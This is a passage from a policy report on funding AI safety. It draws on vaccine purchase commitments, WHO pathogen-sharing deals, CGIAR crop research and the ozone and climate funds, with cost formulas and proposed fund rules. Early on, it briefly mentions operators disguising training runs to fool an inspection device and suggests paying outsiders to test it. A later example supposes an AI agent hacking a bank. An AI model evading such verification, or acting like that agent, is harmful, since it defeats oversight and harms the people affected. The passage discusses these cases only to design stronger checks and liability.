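- In a blind trial, the device must catch at least 95 of 100 training runs and raise no more than 2 false alarms in 100 ordinary jobs. It must slow the computers by less than 1%, and hired hackers must fail to extract the model through it.
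- Two national AI institutes run the trial on jobs they have kept secret. A panel with no financial ties to any supplier gives the verdict.

Let *F* be the cost of developing the device, *q* the chance that it passes, *N* the number of subsidised devices and *t* the top-up on each. A company that expects no competitor, and is sure of selling all *N* devices if it passes, gains by trying when

$$qNt > F$$

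If development costs $25 million, the company needs a chance of success above 62.5%. If two companies succeed and split the sales, each receives $20 million and loses $5 million. More competitors can therefore make each less willing to start.

The company also faces uncertain demand. Children will need vaccines every year, but governments will buy inspection devices only if they reach an agreement that requires inspections. Donors could pay $15 million when a device passes the trial and $50,000 for each of the first 500 sales. The total would still be $40 million if all 500 sold, but a company whose device passed would lose only $10 million if no agreement followed.

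Suppliers could game these terms, for example by retaking the trial until they pass. A device that catches only 90% of training runs has about a 6% chance of catching 95 or more out of 100, but about a 45% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. The rules should allow at most one retest, and only after a documented change to the device.

Fake customers are a bigger danger. Under the original terms, a supplier could give a device to a friendly data centre and pay it $30,000 to accept. After collecting the top-up and paying for the device, the supplier would still make $30,000, even if nobody switched the device on. Donors should pay only for devices that a government's inspectors have ordered and used.

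A company with a half-finished product might also lobby for a specification that matches it. Donors would then pay for research that had already been done, as they largely did with pneumococcal vaccine. A data centre's operator could also learn to disguise training as ordinary work after the device had passed. The chikungunya vaccine lost its US licence 21 months after approval, so donors should not release all the money when the device first passes. They could hold back a third for two years and pay outsiders who find ways to fool the device.

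### Grants for surveillance

The Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, gives poorer countries grants to detect and respond to outbreaks. Approved agencies such as WHO and the development banks help carry out the projects. By mid-2024 the fund had raised $2 billion in seed money from 27 contributors, according to its *Investment Case 2025-2027* (2024). It had awarded one round of grants and was about to award a second.

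The fund also claimed that every dollar of grants was bringing in another $6 from governments, development banks and other partners. A figure like this needs checking, because some of those partners would have spent money on the same work anyway. If $4 of the $6 would have come without the grant, each dollar brought in only $2. An official should compare the recipient's budgets from before and after the grant.

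Surveillance grants could help countries without an AI institute collect reports of AI incidents. Companies sell the same models in many countries, so if a hospital in Ghana discovers that a model gives dangerous advice about a drug, a hospital in Canada can use the warning the same day. News of a fault in a shared model is therefore useful abroad even sooner than news of an outbreak.

Developers already hold records of how people everywhere use their models. A national reporting office would therefore add little about failures that developers can see, but more about harm that appears only outside the system, such as fraud against people who never used the model. A first grant could pay for a few staff and a common reporting form, with the country's government covering a rising share of the salaries. Requiring the same share from every country would shut out the poorest, which may have the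 weakest reporting.

### Charging companies for shared samples

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with WHO's laboratory network, objecting that companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share virus samples through the network, and the companies that use it pay a total of $28 million a year, half of what the network cost to run in 2010. Companies with larger flu sales pay more. Most of the money goes to strengthening laboratories and surveillance in poorer countries.

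Vaccine makers that receive samples also sign contracts to reserve part of their pandemic production for WHO, as donations or at affordable prices. The annual payments give WHO an income that does not depend on donors' willingness to give. The promised vaccines are less certain, because no flu pandemic has yet tested whether governments would let them leave the country.

WHO's members have been trying to extend this bargain to other dangerous pathogens. They adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 (WHO), but countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the benefits from them. On 22 May 2026 they gave themselves another year to agree on the annex. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes competing proposals from African countries and the European Union. Both include a laboratory network and binding contracts,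 but they differ on who should hold the samples and genetic data, on what terms others can get them, and when a company starts to owe something in return. Members also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms for WHO to negotiate with manufacturers.

A round of talks in September ended without consensus, though delegates saw positions moving closer (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). That month, one of the agreement's architects warned about the effects of delay (Health Policy Watch, 2026, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*). After another round in November, countries still aimed to finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

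Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that the bargain is weak because companies can often get a pathogen from another source, and tracking who used which sample may be impractical. Tying data to payment can also slow down scientists who need the data. He would impose the obligations when a company seeks approval for a product or sells it, since governments have firmer control at that point.

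Similar payments could support a shared pool of AI incident reports or secret test questions. Developers would pay an annual fee based on revenue to fund checking reports and replacing tests that are no longer useful. But Love's objection applies with some force to incident data. The largest developers have far more records of their own than any pool could offer, so those best able to pay have the least need to join. Secret tests suit this model better because a developer cannot get the same independent result elsewhere.

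Governments could also require a contribution from any company that sells AI to public agencies. The fee would then no longer depend on proving who used the data, and researchers could have free access to whatever is safe to share.

### When the emergency ends

Funding for preparedness tends to rise after a disaster and fall as people forget it. Outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus have occurred since 2007, yet there was still no licensed vaccine in September 2026. By then the current outbreak had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths (CEPI, *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling*, 2026). The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response called a health emergency "a sign of failure" in a report on mpox, another known disease that caught countries unprepared (International Health Policies, *IHP news 905*, 2026).

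Even well-known funds fall short. Gavi (2025) announced in June 2025 that it had secured just over $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it wanted for its next five years, although some donors had yet to pledge. WHO's *Contingency fund for emergencies* shows a wider gap. The fund, which pays for the first days of a response, released nearly $30 million in 2025 and received $10.6 million. At that rate, a reserve of $60 million would run out in about three years.

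WHO is exposed to these swings because more than 75% of its budget comes from voluntary contributions (Curl 2024), which donors can withdraw at any time. Some observers thought WHO was slow to declare COVID-19 an emergency because it feared losing China's money. That is hard to prove, but an AI body would face the same suspicion if it depended on voluntary contributions from the countries whose companies it had to criticise. Curl recommends that such a body be able to carry out its core work even if it lost every voluntary contribution.

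Money for an AI fund would probably be easiest to raise just after a serious incident. Its organisers could have ten-year pledge agreements ready to sign while governments are still paying attention. They could also ask donors to commit in advance to an automatic payment, such as $50 million within 30 days of an incident that two national institutes rate as severe. Automatic payments would speed up the response, but the long pledges matter more because researchers would do most of the preventive work in the years between incidents.

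## Agricultural research consortia as a financing model

Crop research also needs steady funding in years without a crisis, because a new variety can take a decade or more to reach farmers. CGIAR, formerly the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, has raised such funding since 1971. It is a network of 13 research centres that breed crops, keep seed collections and study farming in poorer countries. An AI equivalent would be a group of safety institutes that share donors but work on different problems.

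### Four institutes in search of donors

In the 1960s the Ford and Rockefeller foundations supported four crop institutes, in the Philippines, Mexico, Colombia and Nigeria. Costs rose quickly, so each foundation capped its 1968 support at $750,000 per institute and the two looked for other donors. *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020) reprints an account of the search. The US aid agency, USAID, had held back because Congress opposed helping foreigners grow crops that might compete with American ones, but it joined after disastrous harvests in India and Pakistan. Canada's government turned down its aid agency's request because unsold wheat was piling up at home.

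After a conference in Italy in 1969, the donors organised themselves, and in 1971 sixteen of them committed $20.2 million a year to the four institutes. They added seven centres for crops and livestock in the 1970s, then six more for subjects such as forests, fish, water and food policy. Some centres have since merged. Each centre leads on its own problems, such as rice at IRRI and maize and wheat at CIMMYT.

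The centres leave much of the work to national programmes. For example, a centre might breed wheat that resists a disease. A national programme would then cross it with local varieties, test it on local soils and release the result. This works only where the national programme has staff and money. Almost a third of the 44 African countries with data spent less on public agricultural research in 2015 than in 2000. IFPRI's *Agrifood science in transition* (2025) calls for reviving the work of ISNAR, a former CGIAR centre that helped countries build up their research systems.

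### One contract for seeds

CGIAR counts about 700,000 samples in its seed banks. The centres share them under the Standard Material Transfer Agreement, which the members of an international treaty on plant genetic resources adopted in 2006. Anyone who takes a sample for research, breeding or training accepts the same terms. Recipients cannot claim rights that would keep others from getting the sample in the form they received it. A company can sell a variety bred from the sample, but it must pay 0.77% of sales to an international fund if it stops others from using that variety for further breeding. Otherwise, payment is voluntary.

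This rule raised almost nothing in its first decade, partly because breeding takes so long. The agreement has been more useful for avoiding negotiations. If *n* institutes each had to agree terms with every other, they would need

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

contracts, which is 78 for 13 institutes. With a standard contract, nobody has to negotiate at all.

### The ten-to-one estimate

Alston and colleagues collected all the studies they could find that estimated the return on CGIAR's research. They converted 203 estimates from 78 studies into benefit-cost ratios. The median ratio was 9.5, and a few very large estimates raised the mean to 26.3. After adjusting for differences between the studies, they concluded that a dollar of research had returned about ten dollars of benefits. Research by developing countries' own public agencies returned about as much.

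The SoAR Foundation, which advocates for agricultural research, paid for this work, and one of its aims was to encourage donors. The researchers nevertheless acknowledge its weaknesses. Evaluators may prefer to study successes, almost all the estimates concern crops, and there is little evidence on the centres added since 1980, which received almost 30% of the budget in 2017.

Alston and colleagues checked whether a few successes could pay for everything else by adding up the benefits in nine studies of very successful crop varieties, which came to $1,783 billion. They credited half of this to public research and half of the public share to CGIAR. CGIAR's share, $446 billion, was about 7.5 times the $59.7 billion cost of all its work, including its failures. This is a good answer to the worry about selection, because they counted the benefits of all CGIAR's other research as zero.

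It is harder to answer the objection that CGIAR gets too much credit. National agencies outspend it by about 15 to 1, and Alston and colleagues admit that there is hardly any evidence for splitting the credit equally. If *s* is CGIAR's share of the $891 billion credited to public research, the ratio is

$$\frac{891s}{59.7}$$

so CGIAR breaks even when *s* is 6.7%. Dividing the credit in proportion to spending would give it about 6.3%, and the ratio would fall to 0.9. That is too harsh, because national agencies spent much of their money on unrelated work and the nine studies leave out CGIAR's other successes. But the uncertainty is far greater than the narrow statistical range around the ten-to-one average suggests.

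The estimate also leaves out most of the environmental damage from the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice that began in the 1960s. The new varieties did best with irrigation and fertiliser, and in parts of India farmers depleted the groundwater. Farmers with irrigated land tended to gain first, while those who could not use the new seeds still faced lower prices for their crops. But cheaper food helped poor consumers, and higher yields reduced the need to clear land. Farm productivity also grew unevenly between regions. By 2016 it was 2.6 times its 1961 level in Asia and the Pacific but only 1.3 times in sub-Saharan Africa, where CGIAR has spent the most.

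Alston and colleagues recommend at least doubling public spending on agricultural research. Whether this is justified under Samuelson's condition depends on what the next dollar would achieve. They see no evidence of diminishing returns, but a high average return on past spending does not establish that additional spending would do as well.

Donors have benefited too. A CGIAR brief written to show the network's value to the United States traces about 60% of American wheat to CGIAR breeding material. Alston and colleagues cite a 1996 estimate that American gains from CGIAR's wheat and rice were enough to cover the cost of the whole network. The United States therefore had reason to pay even if nobody else did, as in Olson's privileged group, but it cut its support in 2025.

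### From untied to tied money

CGIAR pools the money donors give through Windows 1 and 2 of its trust fund. CGIAR decides how to spend Window 1 money, while each donor picks the programme that receives its Window 2 money. Donors can also fund a single centre, through Window 3 or directly, usually for a particular project.

Untied money made up about three-quarters of total funding in the early 1980s, half in 2000 and a third in 2010. All the net growth after 2000 came from tied money. Total funding peaked at almost $1.1 billion (in 2016 dollars) in 2014 and then fell by 22% in three years.

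The untied share is now much smaller. In the 2026 budget it approved in December, CGIAR (2025) expected $104 million in untied money (Window 1) and about $94 million in earmarked pooled money. It also expected $9.7 million from a 2% levy on Window 3 and direct grants, which implies that those grants total about $485 million. Untied money would then be about 15% of the total.

Donors like tied grants because they can choose the project and point to the results. CGIAR's rules also make tied grants cheaper. All donors pay a 2% levy, but it does not cover shared costs such as management and evaluation, so about $20 million of the $104 million in untied Window 1 funding goes towards those costs. Donors of untied money therefore lose about 19% of it to shared costs on top of the levy, and donors of tied money are in effect free riding on them.

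*Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)* (Mendes, 2025) recommends reviewing the levy and giving a seat on CGIAR's council to every funder whose weighted contributions pass a threshold. New funders could qualify by pledging funds for at least three years.

### The American cuts

Before the Trump administration dismantled it in 2025, USAID spent about $150 million a year on agricultural science, including work at CGIAR centres. The Pulitzer Center's *For the World’s Food Supply, Federal Funding Cuts Have Long-Term Impacts* (2026) reports that the withdrawal left CIMMYT with a $60 million gap. The State Department later promised the centre $32 million from a fund for countering Chinese influence, citing claims that China might try to move the centre closer to China. A former USAID official warned that the funding might not be repeated. Philip Pardey, one of the researchers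 behind the ten-to-one estimate, expects the cuts to affect farm productivity in the 2030s and 2040s, by which time the politicians who made them will probably have left office.

CGIAR budgeted $344 million for its pooled windows and related income in 2025 but spent about $264 million. Its first budget for 2026 was $221 million. The outlook for its research programmes then improved by $52 million, to $229 million, according to Milach and Sundstrom's *2025–30 Science & Innovation Portfolio* (2026). Of that increase, $46 million was earmarked, so some programmes gained a lot and others nothing. Another centre, the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, ended 2025 with enough reserves for about 86 days, according to its *Finances* page.

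CGIAR protected the seed banks' $26.5 million from the cuts. The seed banks can also get support from a separate endowment, which stood at $302 million according to Crop Trust's *Donors and Funding Status 30 June 2026* (2026). A 4% annual payout would provide about $12 million a year, regardless of donors' current views on foreign aid.

CGIAR has also reorganised itself repeatedly. It ran one set of research programmes from 2011 to 2021, and by 2020 it was working to bring the centres under a common board and management. It launched another set of programmes in 2025 under temporary leaders, and in June 2026 it replaced the board with one made up of 12 centre chairs and six independent members. That month CGIAR's head, Ismahane Elouafi, told funders in *EMD Update* that the organisation must become "smaller in bureaucracy".

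### What AI safety could borrow

A division of labour would suit AI safety because researchers disagree about which approaches will work. If one institute studied how to monitor AI agents and another how to verify compliance with agreements, a failure at one would not stop the other. Unrestricted funding would let each institute drop a weak project without asking a donor's permission. It could also pay for work that donors seldom choose, such as maintaining software and publishing negative results.

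Local adaptation would carry over well from crop research to AI testing. Suppose a centre writes 1,000 requests that test whether a model will help with fraud. An Indonesian institute could translate them, but it should also replace American tax scams with ones that Indonesians encounter. It would then send the new requests back to the centre, just as national breeders share their results. The existing network of AI institutes could do this work, although poorer countries would need grants for staff, as they did for their crop programmes.

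It would also help to have a standard contract that let recipients adapt a test for research and evaluation, but required them to report faults, share their adaptations and keep the questions out of training data. CGIAR's rule of giving samples to anyone on the same terms would be wrong for dangerous material, so the contract would need separate terms for open, delayed and vetted release, following the procedure for dual-use findings.

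### Where the comparison fails

Farmers had a strong reason to adopt new seed because they could see that it raised their yields. An AI developer may have no such reason to adopt a safety method that slows its products down and guards against an accident that might never happen. A funder can therefore infer almost nothing from the ten-to-one return about what AI safety research would return.

Crop breeders also had decades to do their work. Pests and diseases evolve, but not as fast as AI models, which can become several times more capable in a year. The UK's hardest cyber test took five months to build, and the first models to beat it did so on their first attempt. If a consortium spent a year agreeing on priorities, its plan would often be out of date by the time it was finished.

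A public body can be useful without matching private budgets. CGIAR accounts for only about 1% of the world's agricultural research spending. Bayer spends nearly $2.5 billion a year on such research, mostly on projects it can sell, but it relies on CIMMYT to catch new crop diseases early. AI safety institutes could similarly concentrate on what companies neglect, although the gap in funding is larger. The largest AI companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, far more than any company spent on seeds.

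Research centres working on AI risk would have to operate with fewer people than crop institutes, because AI companies can pay researchers much more than a crop institute's competitors ever did and experiments on large models are expensive. A centre with $50 million a year could support 200 researchers if each cost $250,000, including computing power, but only 50 if each cost $1 million. A consortium with many centres could easily end up with too few good researchers in each.

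### A consortium of four institutes

These terms would keep the division of labour while avoiding some of CGIAR's problems:

| Feature | Proposed rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of centres | Four, based at existing institutes where possible | In the 1990s CGIAR added centres while its real funding shrank |
| Core share | At least 60% of each centre's income is untied | Centres can change direction quickly |
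| Earmarking cap | No more than 40% is tied to a donor's choice of project | Donors keep some influence without setting the whole agenda |
| Largest donor | No more than 25% of a centre's income | One government's withdrawal would not close a centre |
| Shared costs | The same percentage charge on tied and untied money | Tied grants are no longer cheaper |
| Pledges | Five years, with two years' notice of withdrawal | Researchers can accept jobs with some confidence |
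| Reserves | Six months of spending | Centres have time to replace a lost donor |

The centres could work on monitoring AI agents, interpretability, verifying agreements, and adapting tests to other languages and countries. The centre that adapts tests should be in a country that does not build leading AI systems. Tests for the most dangerous capabilities would stay with the few well-secured national evaluators, so the consortium could publish most of its work.

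An earmarking cap has a drawback, because it magnifies cuts. If *U* is a centre's untied income and *c* is the cap, the most tied money it can accept is

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\,U$$

If tied money is capped at 40% of total income, a centre with $60 million of untied money can accept $40 million of tied money. If its untied money falls to $30 million, it can accept only $20 million, and its total income halves. The cap should therefore use a three-year average and apply only to new grants, so that a centre does not have to abandon a good project halfway.

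Donors should agree at the start on which signs of failure would trigger a review:

- The untied share falls below 60% two years in a row.
- The consortium adds a centre although the existing ones lack core funding.
- Shared costs rise above 15% of spending.
- After three years, no developer or national institute uses a centre's main methods.
- The consortium begins a second reorganisation within five years.

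To avoid the selection problem in CGIAR's evaluations, an outside reviewer should choose finished projects at random and publish what each one achieved. The donors should also set a closing date for the consortium. Some of CGIAR's founders thought the institutes might finish their job in 20 or 25 years, but nobody set an end date, and the network has now lasted 55 years. Donors to an AI safety consortium should review it sooner, perhaps after seven years, and close each centre unless they vote to renew it.

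## Climate and ozone funds as a financing model

A research consortium can develop a safety method, but some countries will not have the money to use it. Environmental funds have dealt with a similar problem by paying poorer countries to adopt cleaner technology.

The Multilateral Fund supports the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Global Environment Facility (GEF) finances climate and nature projects under several treaties. The Green Climate Fund, which governments set up in 2010, pays for projects that cut emissions or help people adapt to a warmer climate.

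| | Multilateral Fund | GEF | Green Climate Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Richer members of the treaty | Mainly richer governments | 46 countries by early 2025, nine of them developing |
| Formula | The UN's budget scale, which depends mostly on national income | Voluntary pledges every four years, with past shares as a guide | Voluntary pledges |
| Costs covered | The agreed extra cost of obeying the treaty | The agreed extra cost of benefits to the global environment | All or part of a project, through grants, loans and investments |
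| Who decides | Seven richer and seven poorer countries | A council of 32, in which a contested vote needs 60% of countries and donors of 60% of the money | Twelve members from richer countries and twelve from poorer ones |

The ozone fund comes closest to billing its donors. According to the Multilateral Fund, an expert panel estimates every three years what poorer countries will need to meet their obligations, and the treaty's members then agree on a budget. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* set the budget for 2024–26 at $965 million, of which donors owed $175.2 million a year in new money. A country assessed at the maximum share of 22% would owe about $38.5 million a year. But nobody can force a government to pay, and EnviroNews Nigeria (2023) reported that some delegations questioned whether the contributions were binding.

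### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Protecting the ozone layer is an aggregate-effort good, so cuts in rich countries would have achieved little if China and India had filled their new refrigerators with the same chemicals. Both countries stayed out of the treaty at first, objecting that rich countries had caused the damage and were now asking poor ones to pay more for refrigeration.

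Diplomats answer this objection with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every country must help solve the problem, but those that did more to cause it, or have more money, must do more. The ozone treaty gave developing countries a grace period before their limits began. In 1990 its members also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and China and India then joined the treaty.

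The Paris climate agreement also includes the principle, but its terms are looser. Each government chooses its own target and faces no court or trade penalty for missing it. The ozone treaty gave poorer countries time and money in return for limits that eventually bound them too.

In November 2026, the ozone treaty's members renewed their fund in Kigali. At the UN climate summit that month, negotiators drafted a main decision that restated the principle (UNFCCC, *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision*, 2026), but countries could not agree on it. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, the UN's climate chief, Stiell (2026), pointed to progress on other items, including help for the least developed countries with their adaptation plans.

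### Smaller budgets and an American exit

All three funds have lost funding or expect to receive less. The ozone fund's budget for 2027–29 is $695 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat, but only $360 million of that is new money, and the rest is unspent money it already has. New contributions will be almost a third lower than in 2024–26.

The expert panel estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks. Donors had already objected to an earlier version, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The panel had calculated the cost of cuts from the maximum each country was allowed to use, but some countries use much less. Australia and the United States added that the previous budget had far exceeded what poorer countries needed.

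The $335 million left over gives the donors' argument some support, but unspent money can also mean that a fund approves projects too slowly. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) called the underspending a missed opportunity. The agency campaigns for faster cuts, so it would be inclined to take that view.

The Global Environment Facility's donors pledged $3.9 billion for the four years from July 2026, down from $5.3 billion in the previous round. Reaching that figure took 18 months of negotiation, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 31 May* (2026). Ozone budgets can also be late. Because of the pandemic, members didn't settle the 2021–23 budget until July 2022, halfway through the period (IISD).

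The Green Climate Fund had approved $16 billion of projects in 133 countries by early 2025, according to e-mc2.gr's *After US cuts cash, Green Climate Fund head urges others*. That is nearly four times what the ozone fund has approved since 1991. The United States had promised the climate fund $6 billion in two pledges and had paid $2 billion when the Trump administration cancelled the rest in 2025. In January 2026 the country left the fund and gave up its board seat (U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces the United States’ Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund* (2026)).

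American delegates pressed for a smaller budget at the ozone talks but did not walk out. One likely reason they stayed is that American chemical companies sell substitutes for the restricted chemicals.

### Why the ozone fund is judged a success

The Montreal Protocol's members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, and the ozone layer is on course to recover by 2066, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol’s Kigali Amendment 10th Anniversary* (2026). The fund's committee has approved $4.27 billion for more than 10,000 projects, 90% of which are complete. IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) attributes the treaty's success "in large part" to the fund.

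It is hard to prove how much the ozone fund contributed to the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, because other conditions also helped. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the best-known group, CFCs. Once those companies had substitutes to sell, a phase-out threatened them less. Governments could measure the chemicals in tonnes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a country that refused to join risked losing both its suppliers and its customers. These conditions arose within a few years of one another, and nobody can observe what would have happened in the 1990s without the fund.

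The trade measures still have some force. In 2025 the members suspended North Korea's right to trade with them in HCFCs, a group of ozone-depleting refrigerants, which they had never done to any country before.

Measurement under the treaty has been less reliable than its reputation suggests. HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making a common refrigerant. Argentina, China, India and Mexico all reported producing it in 2024, but only China reported emitting any. The Environmental Investigation Agency doubts the other three countries' reports of zero emissions, because studies have found leaks even at plants with the best equipment. Scientists who sample the atmosphere also find more of the gas than countries' reports can explain. In Kigali, governments responded by encouraging one another to share data and asking for more analysis.

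### Which conditions hold for AI

Like CFCs, advanced AI has few leading producers, and even fewer companies make the chips those producers need. But the best downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones, and anyone can copy them much more easily than they could have copied a CFC plant.

A risky AI model has no ready substitute. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, but a safer AI system may be slower, more expensive or less capable. DuPont could make money by selling its customers the replacement coolant, whereas an AI developer that holds back a dangerous model usually has nothing to sell in its place.

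Measurement is even harder. A model's danger cannot be measured in tonnes, as emissions can, and air sampling cannot reveal untested models as it can reveal banned gases. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) suggests learning from the UN's climate science panel, which assesses evidence for governments under great uncertainty. A similar panel could define adequate testing, and a fund would need that definition before paying for tests. But the panel could not tell the fund whether a given hospital had done them.

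Trade measures might work if they targeted chips, since governments can block chip shipments. They would work badly against the country that makes the leading models. Most of the world could do without North Korea's refrigerants, but if the United States stayed outside an AI agreement, members that refused to buy American AI would also hurt themselves.

The ozone fund pays poorer countries because their factories and refrigerators would otherwise have added to the ozone damage. A similar AI fund for poorer adopters would not reach the sources of the gravest risks, a handful of developers in the United States and China. Blomquist and colleagues worried that the public-good label could obscure those developers' responsibility. They also want safety requirements to leave room for poorer countries to use AI for development.

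The ozone treaty's division of countries into developed and developing would fit AI badly. The treaty lists China as developing, and its fund helped pay for a Chinese refrigerator maker, Hisense Kelon, to change the foam in its products. But China is a leading developer of AI. An AI fund should group countries by their role in AI, so that those with frontier developers have heavier duties and those that only buy AI can claim help.

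### The extra cost of a safer hospital system

Suppose a country wants AI in its hospitals. A system that reads scans and drafts notes costs $10 million, and the same system with independent testing and monitoring costs $12 million. Under the ozone fund's rule, the country pays the $10 million it would have spent anyway, and the fund pays the difference:

$$\text{grant} = \$12\text{ million} - \$10\text{ million} = \$2\text{ million}$$

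Paying only the extra cost of the safer version appeals to donors, who don't have to buy the whole system, and to the country, which gets the added safety at no extra cost. But it gives the seller a reason to raise the price of the safer version to $13 million, since the hospital's bill stays the same. The fund could guard against this by setting a maximum grant before it invites bids, and by making the country pay a tenth of the extra cost to give it a reason to bargain. The ozone treaty's members similarly asked for cost-effectiveness thresholds when they extended the work of its fund to new chemicals.

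A factory usually needs to convert only once, but a hospital has to keep monitoring. Suppose the $2 million covers $800,000 of initial tests and five years of monitoring at $240,000 a year. If the seller replaces the underlying model every year and each replacement needs $300,000 of new tests, four replacements add $1.2 million, and the true extra cost is $3.2 million.

Even the ozone fund has had to pay for some factories to change chemicals twice. Many factories replaced older chemicals with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs too, and they made firms that had already converted once eligible for money again (Ozone Secretariat). An AI fund would have to pay for repeated changes much more often.

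Another difficulty is that the GEF's rule covers the extra cost of *global* benefits, while monitoring a hospital's AI mainly protects that hospital's patients, much as tests in Swahili mainly benefit Kenya. An international fund that pays the $2 million should therefore require the hospital to share its test results and incident reports with other countries.

### What would the country have bought anyway?

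The $2 million figure is right only if the country would otherwise have bought the untested system. If it had planned to spend $11.5 million on a version with most of the testing, the true extra cost is $500,000, and the other $1.5 million replaces money the country would have spent itself. The health ministry knows its own plans better than the fund does, and it gets more money if it describes them as less careful than they are.

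The ozone fund has struggled with this question even though it deals in tonnes. Each country's HFC limits start from a baseline, which for most developing countries is

$$\text{baseline} = \text{average HFC use in 2020–22} + 65\%\text{ of the earlier HCFC baseline}$$

The second part allows for growth, because governments expected countries to replace many of their remaining HCFCs with HFCs. But by 2020–22, developing countries were using only 41% of their HCFC baseline on average. The Environmental Investigation Agency argues that the formula therefore overstates how much HFC most of them would have needed. Of the 73 national plans the fund had approved, 61 allowed more HFC use in 2029 than in 2020–22.

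Three plans that countries submitted in December 2025 show how hard it is to judge this. The figures are in thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent:

| Country | Baseline | Average use, 2020–22 | Use in 2024 | Proposed limit for 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 390 | 155 | 390 | 331 |
| Ethiopia | 347 | 229 | 200 | 312 |
| Serbia | 3,262 | 3,082 | 2,900 | 2,936 |

Botswana's use had grown so fast by 2024 that it would have to cut by 15% to meet its limit, even though the limit is more than double its average use in 2020–22. Ethiopia's use had fallen, and its plan would let it rise by 56%. A donor who looked only at the baselines would see a cut of at least 10% in each country.

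Whether the money was well spent also depends on the choice of baseline. The agency calculates that HFC projects cost about $6 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided, which is very cheap. But the fund's staff found that almost all the approved plans would appear to make the climate worse if measured against countries' latest HFC use. Neither comparison is quite fair, because HFC use would have grown without the plans, but not by as much as forecast.

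For an AI fund, let *g* be the grant and *b* the share of recipients that would have bought testing and monitoring without it. The cost of each additional safe system is

$$\frac{g}{1-b}$$

For a $2 million grant, that is $5 million if 60% would have bought them anyway and $20 million if 90% would have.

The fund can estimate *b* better with a lottery than by asking applicants. Suppose 40 hospitals qualify and there is money for 20. The fund could draw lots and check a year later whether the other 20 paid for testing themselves. If 12 did, *b* is about 60%, and the next round should offer smaller grants or go to poorer hospitals. An estimate from only 20 hospitals would be rough, but still better than relying on a ministry's word. Some people will dislike a lottery for safety money, but a fund that can't pay everyone has to turn some hospitals away.

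### Relabelled aid

Donors' contributions also need a baseline, which is the aid they would have given anyway. The 1992 climate convention promised developing countries "new and additional" money without defining either word, and poorer countries have complained ever since that donors rename aid they were already giving. Suppose a government that spends $100 million a year on health aid announces $20 million for AI safety in hospitals and cuts its other health aid to $80 million. The AI fund can truthfully report a $20 million contribution, but the recipients have no more money than before and may have lost vaccines.

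A government can also relabel an existing project as AI risk reduction without spending any more. If it was already paying for hospital software abroad, it can add a paragraph about responsible AI and count the whole grant. Headline budgets can also make contributions look larger than they are, even when nobody intends to mislead. Donors are giving about half of the ozone fund's $695 million budget for 2027–29, but a reader who hears only the total might assume they are giving all of it.

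Moving aid money from a failing project to a good one helps people even if total aid stays flat. And because aid budgets are falling, a donor that keeps its total steady may be making more effort than one that "adds" money to a shrinking budget. But a fund that claims to fill a shortfall in safety spending should count only new money.

The UN's proposed AI fund, or any other, could ask each donor to publish its average annual aid spending over the previous three years next to its total for the current year. In the example, both figures would be $100 million, so the fund would record the $20 million as a transfer from existing aid. A government could still claim that it had planned to cut aid but kept it level for the sake of the fund. Nobody can check that claim, so the fund shouldn't give credit for it. Counting only the part of a grant that pays for testing or monitoring would exclude the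 hospital software.

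## Deciding who should pay, and working out a fund's budget

Rich governments paid for the ozone fund, although a few chemical companies had made most of the damaging gases and profited from them. Many people would object to funding AI safety the same way. A handful of companies create the gravest risks, so these critics think the companies should pay to reduce them, and that calling AI safety a global public good wrongly shifts the bill to governments.

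### The case for making developers pay

Suppose a new AI product would earn its developer $50 million and be worth only its price to customers. It would also cause $160 million of expected harm to outsiders, but a $30 million precaution would reduce that to $60 million. If the developer has to pay for any harm, releasing the product would cost it at least $90 million, which is more than it would earn, so it holds the product back. If a public fund buys the precaution and the developer owes nothing for the remaining harm, the developer releases the product and earns $50 million, while everyone else loses $90 million, including the cost of the precaution. A grant can make a product safer, but the developer also needs a reason to consider not releasing it.

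Shared responsibility can also give developers an excuse, as Blomquist and colleagues feared. A company might pay $20 million a year into a safety fund, skip $200 million of precautions, and tell a regulator that it had done its part. Any fund should therefore state in writing that contributing does not reduce a company's legal duties.

At a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a frontier lab should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She also wanted her government to be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and thought buyers should make this a condition of the sale.

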